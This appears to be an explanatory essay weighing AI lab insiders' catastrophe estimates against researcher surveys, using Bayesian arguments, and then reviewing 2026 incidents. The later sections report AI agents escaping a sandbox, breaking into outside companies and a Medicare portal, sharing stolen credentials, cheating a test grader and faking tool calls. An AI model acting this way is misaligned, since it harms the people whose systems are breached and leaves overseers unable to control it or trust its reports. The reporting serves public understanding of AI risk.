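The time frame of an estimate is easily misreported. The body of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives the time frame of Hubinger's estimate as within the next decade, but the summary above it says "this decade", which would leave about four years.

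One simple way to turn a long-run estimate into a ten-year one is to spread the risk evenly. A 5 percent chance over a century then becomes about 0.5 percent per decade, and Hubinger's figure is at least twenty times as high. But hardly anyone thinks the risk is spread evenly, because it depends on when very capable machines arrive.

The other way is to use the researchers' own forecasts of that date. In 2023 they collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 28 percent by 2036. If we crudely assume that such machines will come sooner or later, that they are equally dangerous whenever they come, and that any catastrophe follows soon after, then 28 percent of the total risk falls before 2036. The median researcher's total estimate of 5 percent then implies a 1.4 percent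 risk before 2036, and Hubinger's minimum is about seven times as high.

| Figure for researchers | Value | Hubinger's 10% or more, as a multiple | Amodei's 25%, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 mean, no deadline | 16.2% | At least 0.6 | 1.5 |
| December 2024 mean, no deadline | 18% | At least 0.6 | 1.4 |
| December 2024 median, no deadline | 10% | At least 1 | 2.5 |
| 2023 median, no deadline | 5% | At least 2 | 5 |
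| 2023 median, share falling before 2036 on researchers' own forecasts | 1.4% | At least 7 | Not comparable |
| 2023 median for 100 years, spread evenly, per decade | 0.5% | At least 20 | Not comparable |

The gap between Hubinger and the typical researcher can be anything from nothing to a factor of twenty. Estimates that ignore his deadline deserve less weight, because the deadline is half of what he said. A factor of about seven is the most reasonable estimate, although it rests on rough assumptions and the researchers' forecasts date from 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and many of the same researchers would presumably expect very capable machines sooner if AI Impacts asked them today. Some of the gap between an estimate from September 2026 and a baseline from 2023 or 2024 therefore comes from the difference in dates.

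Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI ever destroys humanity, then learns at a lab that superintelligence is much closer than she thought. If that changes only her timing, her estimate for the next decade can rise to 5 percent at most. To agree with Hubinger, she must also come to think the technology more dangerous, perhaps because there is less time to prepare. Someone whose total was already 16 percent could reach Hubinger's minimum by moving about three fifths of it into the next ten years. Inside information about speed alone could therefore bring many of the more worried half of the field to estimates like Hubinger's, but not the other half.

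### Researchers in industry and in universities

Grace and colleagues found that researchers in companies and universities gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, on both the extinction questions and the question about extremely bad outcomes. The industry researchers were, if anything, slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75 percent for an extremely good outcome against 10 percent in academia. If working near the most advanced models made people more afraid, we might expect industry researchers to give higher estimates of bad outcomes than academics.

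This is some evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but it is weak evidence about frontier labs. "Industry" covers every company whose employees publish at these conferences, and most of them do not train the most capable models. The survey's published results give no separate figure for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Industry researchers were also less likely to take part. In a random sample that the team checked, they were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If staff at secretive companies were the most likely to ignore the invitation, the industry median mainly reflects the views of researchers at other companies.

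Seniority made little difference to estimates in the field as a whole. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those who had spent twenty years or more in their field. If Samuel Marks is right that concern rises with seniority at Anthropic, the reason could be that senior staff have access to secrets, but it could also be that the most senior people include the company's safety-minded founders.

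How much respondents had thought about the subject seems to matter more than their employer or seniority. On the extinction questions, the median was 9 percent for those who had thought about it a lot and 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. The paper also reports that 71 percent of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of the others. This is hard to believe, because another table in the same appendix puts the median for an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent for both groups, and a group in which 71 percent answer above 10 percent cannot have a median of 5. The difference between 9 and 5 percent is safer to use, though as Grace and colleagues point out, people may think about the risk a great deal because it already worries them.

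Hubinger thinks about this risk for a living, so respondents who had thought hard about it are a fairer comparison for him than the average author. His estimate of total risk may be quite close to theirs, but it covers a much shorter period.

In a survey that asked AI scientists to name their main worry about the technology, only about 3 percent chose existential risk, and the share was the same in academia and industry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person's main worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, more than for any other scenario on the list. Still, the 3 percent figure suggests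 that most researchers who give a 5 or 10 percent estimate when asked don't let it guide what they do. Lab employees who resign or post about extinction are in a different state of mind from a professor who gives the same estimate in a survey.

The most direct comparison between frontier labs and universities comes from interviews that Severin Field and colleagues conducted in 2025 and published in 2026. They spoke to 25 leading researchers, some from each group, about AI systems that automate AI research. Twenty considered such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth in capabilities. A sample of 25 prominent people cannot establish how common either view is. The disagreement does fit the survey calculations, in which Hubinger's estimates differ from those of other researchers more over the next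 ten years than over the long run.

### Typical insiders or conspicuous ones

Lab staff as a whole may be no more worried than other researchers, since the public could easily be hearing only from the worried ones. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 270 of the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes gave 25 percent or more. That is several times the number of insiders who have publicly put a figure on the risk. Many researchers are therefore as pessimistic as Amodei, but journalists report his estimate because he is the chief executive of Anthropic, and don't report an unknown lecturer's.

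Self-selected groups without inside information can give far higher estimates than any lab employee mentioned so far, except Kokotajlo. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard University before it began. The mean was 50.5 percent, and the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent bracket, about ten times the median among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to the later date, the multiple-choice format, and a parenthesis that asked about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

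The only well-known survey that covers lab staff who work on the danger has the same limitation. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk, including some at frontier labs, and 44 replied. The typical respondent gave about a 30 percent chance that the future would lose most of its potential value because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome is broader than extinction, since it includes humanity surviving in a badly diminished state, and the respondents had made this risk their profession. Still, the survey shows that high estimates were common in these circles more than a year before ChatGPT and well before any of the models that lab staff now describe as alarming.

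Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks a random sample of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind a question like those of AI Impacts, so the median estimate inside any of these companies is unknown. Coxon's impressions suggest only that it is higher at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

The field may be moving towards the insiders' view. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want frontier development to slow down or stop. In 2023 AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and only 35 percent chose a slower pace, while 38 percent chose a faster one. The two questions differ, since someone may want frontier companies to slow down and the rest of AI to carry on, and neither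 asks for a catastrophe estimate. But if opinion has shifted that far among researchers who have no access to the labs' secrets, public events are enough to cause a good deal of alarm, and comparing the insiders of 2026 with the researchers of 2023 overstates the current gap.

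## How strong would the private evidence have to be?

If evidence caused the gap between the typical machine learning researcher and someone like Dario Amodei, Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. The rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3. To revise an estimate, a person multiplies their old odds by the likelihood ratio:

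new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Going from 1 to 19 to 1 to 3 takes a likelihood ratio of 19 ÷ 3, or about 6.3.

To raise a researcher's estimate of catastrophe from 5 to 25 percent, private evidence would have to be about 6.3 times as probable in a future that ends in catastrophe as in one that doesn't. Suppose that before joining a lab she considers 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 of which end in catastrophe. At the lab she sees a test result that would occur in 30 of those 50 futures (60 percent) and in 90 of the other 950 (9.5 percent). Of the 120 futures consistent with the result, 30, or a quarter, end in catastrophe.

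| Old estimate | New estimate | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest possible probability of the evidence if no catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 3 | 33% |
| 5% | 25% | 6.3 | 16% |
| 1.4% | 10% | 7.8 | 13% |
| 10% | 50% | 9 | 11% |
| 5% | 70% | 44 | 2.3% |

The starting points of 5 and 10 percent are the survey medians from 2023 and 2024. The 25 percent is Amodei's estimate, the 50 percent is roughly Geoffrey Irving's, and the 70 percent is Daniel Kokotajlo's. The row from 1.4 to 10 percent is the comparison with Evan Hubinger that allows for his ten-year deadline. The speakers described somewhat different events, so the ratios are approximate. The baseline also matters a lot, since starting from 10 percent instead of 5 roughly halves the ratio needed to reach Amodei's estimate. A sceptical forecaster at 0.12 percent would need a ratio of about 280 to reach it, and a ratio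 of 3 would move that forecaster only to 0.36 percent.

### What such evidence might look like

A likelihood ratio of 3 is fairly modest. Suppose a lab finds that its new model deceives its supervisors in a test and that retraining does not stop it. A researcher might expect such a finding in 60 percent of the futures that end in catastrophe and 20 percent of those that don't, which gives a ratio of 3. Two independent findings of that strength have a combined ratio of 9, enough to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 10 to 50 percent.

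A ratio of 44 requires evidence that would appear in no more than about one in 44 safe futures. A training log with some worrying passages would not qualify, because such logs are probably common in safe futures. Evidence that a model had kept a plan to take over the company's computers hidden through every safety test, and had nearly succeeded, might qualify.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of human extinction from AI. One suggested event was developers having to try to disable or destroy an AI system worth more than $5 million because it had been seeking power, for example by manipulating people or copying itself. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative each event would be, on a scale where 100 percent means learning outright whether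 AI will cause extinction. The power-seeking event scored 1.6 percent. AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3 percent, and a popular forecasting question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14 percent.

These scores reflect both how likely an event is and how much it would change someone's mind. An event therefore scores low if forecasters already expect it, or if they consider it improbable, even if it would shock them. The scores still give reason to doubt that seeing a very capable unreleased model would by itself raise a sceptic's estimate to 25 percent. Experts in the study gave more weight than superforecasters to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, so seeing such a model could affect them more.

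The Forecasting Research Institute got a similar result from its 2023 exchange between worried and sceptical participants. The answer to one of the best questions they could find that was answerable by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. Again, this is an average over good and bad answers, and a particular answer could move people much further.

Three independent findings with likelihood ratios of 1.85 each would also take someone from 5 to 25 percent, without any single dramatic secret. An insider could gather them over a few years of watching safety methods do slightly worse than hoped. But five failures with the same cause, such as one flaw in the training data, would not be independent and would provide little more evidence than one.

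### Why evidence has to balance

A researcher cannot reasonably expect a job at a lab to make her more worried on average. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current estimate. If she expects that average to be 10 percent, her estimate should already be 10 percent.

This limits the chance, p, that evidence will lift someone from 5 to 25 percent. Her estimate cannot fall below zero in the other cases, so its average is at least 0.25 × p. That average must be 5 percent, so p is at most one in five. It can be that high only if the evidence in every other case leaves her certain that there is no danger. If reassuring evidence would take her only to 3 percent, p falls to one in eleven. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) gives the general rule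 that nobody should see more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will ever grow x-fold. Someone at 5 percent should therefore see at most a 7 percent chance of ever reaching Kokotajlo's 70.

If nearly everyone who joins a lab at 5 percent is at 25 percent or more a few years later, chance is a poor explanation if each of them learned something different. Their earlier estimates may have been badly calibrated. Carlsmith is an example, and he was working for a philanthropic funder, not a lab. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and he soon more than doubled it. He had also given a 65 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied that if he saw such systems, he would still be about 92 percent confident that humanity would be fine. On reflection, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than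 that. He allows that new evidence may have justified part of the change, but his simpler explanation is "I was just wrong".

Carlsmith also noticed that using a new model could alarm him even when it was about as good as he had predicted, because he had accepted the forecast intellectually without quite believing it. People who work with unreleased models every day presumably have this experience earlier and more often. Their alarm may well correct a real mistake, and Carlsmith generally trusts his later, better-informed self. He makes an exception for known biases. For example, someone with a flying phobia shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash now because they know they will panic on the plane. Whether the insider's alarm corrects a mistake or reflects a bias, an outsider who had taken the forecasts seriously from the start would learn little from it.

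Another possibility is that all the hires saw the same bad news. The limit of one in five applies to the chance, judged in advance, that a person's estimate will rise from 5 to 25 percent. If the news is bad, two hundred people who see it can all raise their estimates that much without any of them making a mistake. The remaining possibility is that something other than evidence changed their minds, such as the people they spend time with.

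The argument is limited because an estimate can be more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the rises are smaller than the falls. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts. People in a boat think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 percent chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill them. They therefore put their risk of death at 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign after a mile that tells them so. They have an 80 percent chance of seeing no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. These outcomes average to 8 percent, their current estimate.

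AI risk may work like this for anyone who thinks that very capable AI is probably coming and probably survivable. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* likewise defends people whose worry about AI grows slowly and steadily. But a researcher who estimates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and is 80 percent sure that such AI will arrive can expect to reach only 6.25 percent when it does. A slight increase in worry among most new hires therefore needs no special explanation, but a fivefold increase among most of them does.

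The balance also holds only across good and bad futures taken together. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* explains that as evidence comes in, the average estimate of a true hypothesis rises and the average estimate of a false one falls to compensate. In the example of the 1,000 futures, if each hire ran the test independently, their average estimate would end at about 16 percent in the bad futures and 4.4 percent in the good ones. So if most hires do become more worried, it may be because the danger is real and each of them has found separate evidence of it.

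Some people treat any evidence as a reason to worry more. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes how Spee, who heard the confessions of many accused witches, saw that if a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. A researcher who treats a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, makes the same mistake. Good behaviour may be weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would fake it, but it cannot be evidence of danger unless dangerous models behave well more often than safe ones do.

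### What an insider's number tells an outsider

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that people with identical priors must have the same estimate if their estimates are common knowledge, even if they have seen quite different evidence. The estimates become common knowledge if people tell them to each other and trust each other.

The proof starts with a list of every situation compatible with what an insider and an outsider commonly know. The insider can divide this list into groups by what she might have seen. Her estimate must be the same in every group, say 20 percent, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Her estimate for the whole list is then also 20 percent. By the same argument, the outsider's estimate for the whole list equals the number he has stated. They started from the same prior and the list is the same, so the two numbers must match.

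Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. If both start by assuming that every bias is equally likely, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second at 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, exchanging estimates once is no longer enough, because someone who saw three heads and one tail would say 2/3, as would someone who saw a single head. A stated estimate therefore doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it, and an insider's 20 percent could come from one alarming result or from five years of experiments.

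Readers of a news story don't meet Aumann's conditions, since the insider never hears their estimates in return. But an outsider who shares the insider's prior, trusts her honesty and reasoning, and knows nothing that she doesn't should still adopt her estimate. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. The outsider can therefore benefit from the secret document without seeing it.

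The shared prior is the condition least likely to hold. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He says his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. But he also says they may disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. A worried insider and a relaxed outsider could each suspect the other of doing this.

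An outsider with a different prior can still use an insider's evidence by applying her likelihood ratio to that prior instead of adopting her conclusion. If what she saw at work moved her from 5 to 25 percent, the ratio was 6.3. An outsider who trusts her reading of the evidence should then go from 1 percent to 6 percent, or from 0.1 percent to about 0.6 percent. The calculation requires her estimate from before she saw the evidence, since the ratio is 1 if she was already at 25 percent when she applied for the job.

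### A hundred readers of one document

Suppose an internal document doubles the estimated odds of catastrophe for anyone who reads it, and a hundred employees report that it doubled theirs. An outsider who starts at 5 percent should double his odds only once, which takes him to 9.5 percent, because all the reports rest on the same document. If he treated the employees as independent witnesses, he would double his odds for each one, reaching 87 percent after seven and near certainty after a hundred.

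A hundred employees who agree about the same document are much less likely to have misunderstood it than one employee is, but they can't correct an error in the document itself, such as a badly designed test. Likewise, if several people cite the same experiment in letters or resignations, an outsider should count the experiment once and treat the number of people as a check on its interpretation.

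How far colleagues agree may also indicate how much evidence they have between them. If two employees each went from 5 to 25 percent because of separate findings, they should both reach 68 percent after comparing notes, and three such employees should reach 93 percent. Staff who talk to each other constantly and stay near 25 percent therefore probably don't have many independent findings of that strength. They may be relying on the same few results, or their estimates may not come from inside evidence. Alternatively, the company may keep its teams from sharing what they know.

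### A worried lab with no secrets

A lab's staff can be far more worried than their field even if none of them has private information. Suppose 8,000 of a field's 10,000 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent and the other 2,000 put it at 30 percent. The field's median estimate is 2 percent and its mean is 7.6 percent. If 5 percent of the worried researchers join a frontier lab, compared with 1 percent of the others, the lab hires 100 worried people and 80 unworried ones. The median estimate among its staff is 30 percent and the mean is about 17.6 percent.

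Nobody in this example has changed their mind or seen private information. Yet an outsider who compared the two medians and assumed that evidence explained the difference would infer a likelihood ratio of 21. Comparing the means would give a ratio of about 2.6, which is still wrong but much less so. The median is also very sensitive to how strong the selection effect is. If worried researchers were only three times as likely to join, the lab's median would be 2 percent, the same as the field's, while its mean would still be 14 percent.

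The Forecasting Research Institute selected two groups for their opposing views, and their opening median estimates were 0.10 percent and 25 percent. Someone who assumed that both groups had started from the same prior would conclude from these medians that the worried group held private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333.

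## What do insiders know before everyone else, and does it bear on catastrophe?

The thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 said that AI companies hold private evidence, but did not describe any of it. The evidence could concern any of the dangers they listed, which range from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

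Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, so the letter is mostly testimony about one company. OpenAI did have a large secret at the time, the Q* research that led to o1, but the letter doesn't show whether the signatories had it in mind, because they were asking for permission to speak. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who published confidential information about risk after other routes had failed. They also accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Under those constraints, they could tell outsiders that companies were hiding something, but not how much it should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

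### The lead in months

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tried to estimate the size of the information lead. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with all its private information, and a crystal ball that shows everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He guessed that if his only aim was to learn things that help AI go well, he would value the two equally when n was 2.5. He says he isn't very sure of this, but the lab staff he asked gave a similar median. He would like someone to survey lab staff properly.

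Insiders' lead is short partly because a lab job gives access to only part of one company. Companies keep some projects from their own staff, and Shlegeris thinks a technical job at a lab would close somewhat more than half of the gap between what he knows and what its chief executive knows. Like Shlegeris, employees still have to wait for news of other labs. He often hears the best gossip about one company from friends at another.

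He looked at three areas of knowledge: safety work and corporate attitudes, what the models can do, and algorithms and architecture. He thinks safety work is the most important, but his clearest examples come from the other two. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so its staff could see that the model was more intelligent than outsiders might have expected. The company kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. By 2026 competition had shortened such delays. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the general public, but it published the model's evaluation results a month after staff began using it.

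Fewer algorithmic secrets have mattered for safety. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how much data to use in training a model of a given size, before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris also thinks OpenAI staff learned long before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) on multi-step tasks would not produce massive gains. Knowing this would have made outsiders who expected such gains less worried about rapid progress. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

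The comparison with a crystal ball may understate what an employee learns on the job. She can run her own experiments on an unreleased model and ask the person who trained it why it failed, whereas a crystal ball would only let her watch. The estimate also measures how useful the information is to a safety researcher, not how much it would raise or lower a catastrophe estimate. A detailed account of how a lab trains its models' character could be very useful to a researcher without changing how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

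Still, an information lead of about 2.5 months doesn't easily explain a gap in estimates that has lasted for years. If it explained why an insider says 25 percent and a well-connected outsider says 5, the outsider should reach 25 percent about eleven weeks later, after learning what the insider knew. Dario Amodei was already estimating 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Much of what the labs were keeping secret then, including o1, was public by December 2024, when the median machine learning researcher's estimate was 10 percent. New secrets could have replaced the old ones, but if each batch were as alarming as the last, outsiders' estimates would have kept rising as they learned about each one.

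This argument has two weaknesses. Most machine learning researchers follow the labs less closely than Shlegeris does, so they may catch up slowly. Some private information also never comes out, so waiting does not close that part of the gap. If private information does explain a lasting difference, it is probably of this kind, such as how well alignment training works or how managers behave when caution requires sacrifices.

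### What happened, and who knew when

Later in 2026 several labs disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments or broken into other people's computers. They gave enough dates to measure directly, in some cases, how long insiders knew before the public did.

On 20 July OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one evaluation, the model was supposed to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service OpenAI uses. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to restrict its outside access, and posted the results on the public site GitHub. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new safeguards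 and restored limited access, all before telling the public about the incidents.

The evaluation was based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Other contestants saw the model's post before OpenAI closed it, and they used its method in a series of record-setting entries. Part of the evidence was therefore public, but outsiders could not have known that a model had escaped a sandbox to post it.

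Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, so for four days its leaders apparently knew no more about the culprit than the public did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

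Some OpenAI staff had known about parts of the problem for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

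"The company knew" can therefore mean that a few engineers knew and their managers did not. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR's independent assessment did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Senator Josh Hawley accuses the company of knowing about it and letting the evaluations continue.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test sessions. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the search found Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, first doing so in April. The security firm Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. According to O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, neither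 Anthropic nor the victims had noticed the intrusions.

Google's Gemini had also broken into three companies during a test that Irregular ran. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July and that Google disclosed the breaches only when the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

OpenAI's slowest disclosure was of a breach in Australia, where an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public,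 and staff noticed it a day and a half later.

The case most relevant to unreleased capabilities is the least documented. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

| What happened | When | When the company knew | When the public learned | Delay before the company knew | Delay before the public learned |
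|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model got round its restrictions | Not disclosed | Several weeks or more before 20 July | 20 July | Not disclosed | Several weeks or more |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July, though one team saw early signs in late May | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | About 10 days | 1 day, or about 8 weeks for the early signs |
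| OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | After 18 September | Up to 54 days | More than 5 weeks |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Up to about 3 months | 6 days |
| Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | End of July | 18 September | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra strayed beyond its authorised scope in tests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 28 September, through the press | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

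Insiders have private information about an incident only between the company's discovery of it and its disclosure. An Anthropic employee who felt uneasy in June could not have been reacting to the Claude breaches, because Anthropic had not yet noticed them. The companies' ignorance may be a good reason to worry, but their staff were as unaware of it as the public.

Most delays before disclosure were shorter than 2.5 months, which fits Shlegeris's estimate, but the table can include only incidents that became public. Google considered its breaches too harmless to disclose and compared them to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. The breaches would still be undisclosed if the Journal had not asked about them. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misaligned behaviour.

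Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that it had learned to inform people sooner. OpenAI says that under its new rules it will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. If it follows these rules, its staff will know about such incidents at most a few weeks before the public does.

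Outsiders sometimes find out before insiders do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such case. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

### Nearer harms or extinction?

None of these incidents killed anyone, and most did limited damage. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records in Australia. Lab staff, including Evan Hubinger, rate present models as low risk. The incidents are therefore relevant to extinction mainly as evidence about how more capable systems will behave, and their value as evidence depends on why the agents acted as they did.

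The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a very difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort could not have improved their scores.

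The incident offers little evidence of catastrophic risk to someone who thinks catastrophe requires an AI system with long-term goals of its own. The agents broke into a company to do well on a test, and METR also concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. The incident would be more worrying to someone who expects disaster from systems that pursue an assigned goal too hard. In one case an agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. Agents with separate tasks shared stolen credentials and divided up the work. According to MeriTalk, about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked tool calls, which made it look as if an agent had run different commands from the ones it ran.

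OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this sort of behaviour. In one run, Axios reports, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. This is the training information Shlegeris most wants. It is more relevant to extinction than the break-ins are, because the reliability of training matters more as models grow more capable. The finding was public by 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

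After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the learned parameters) of the internal model behind most of it. This resembles a warning sign that McCaslin and colleagues had put to superforecasters two years earlier, in which developers have to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it has been seeking power. The match is imperfect because the agents sought access in order to pass a test. But an outsider who counts that as power-seeking could have revised their estimate of the risk in August without knowing anybody at OpenAI.

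Some of the disclosures are reassuring. A News reports Google's statement that Gemini ended each intrusion once it identified the systems as real. In Anthropic's tests, the older model carried on after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the newest, Mythos 5, stopped. This fits lab executives' claim, described in Fortune (2026), that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although their failures can be more serious. But a handful of test runs can't establish such a trend, and Mythos 5 is the model that misbehaved in the British institute's testing.

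OpenAI's account of its long-running model was also fairly hopeful. When the company replayed earlier misbehaviour, its new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It also reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The account is compatible with the attack because the agents involved were running in evaluations with reduced safeguards. But an employee who knew only about the improved safeguards could reasonably have lowered their estimate of catastrophe that day, while one who knew only about the attack could reasonably have raised theirs.

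### Signs of acceleration

Insiders can reply that all this misses what they fear. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that, because staff see unreleased models, it "seems reckless not to take them seriously", though it also calls their warnings impossible to validate and notes that nobody is describing an imminent threat. It reports that the technology keeps improving faster than staff thought possible, and that they expect it to be able to improve itself soon, which would make it much harder to predict or control. If that is the worry, a record of break-ins by present models is mostly irrelevant, and the evidence that matters is how fast AI is taking over AI research. Outsiders have less of this evidence than they would like, and Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had resigned without offering "receipts".

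The labs have started to publish some of what their insiders know. In May 2026 Anthropic promised to release more "detailed information about how our work at Anthropic has sped up", as Axios reported. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

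Claude's share of the work could rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, as it did, without doubling the pace of research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 percent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to take over half the work to double the pace this way. The calculation is crude, because the index may not measure time, and a lab can also use AI to run many more experiments instead of finishing the same ones sooner. But it suggests that the lack of a doubling in August is only weak evidence against a much faster pace later, if the share keeps rising as it did.

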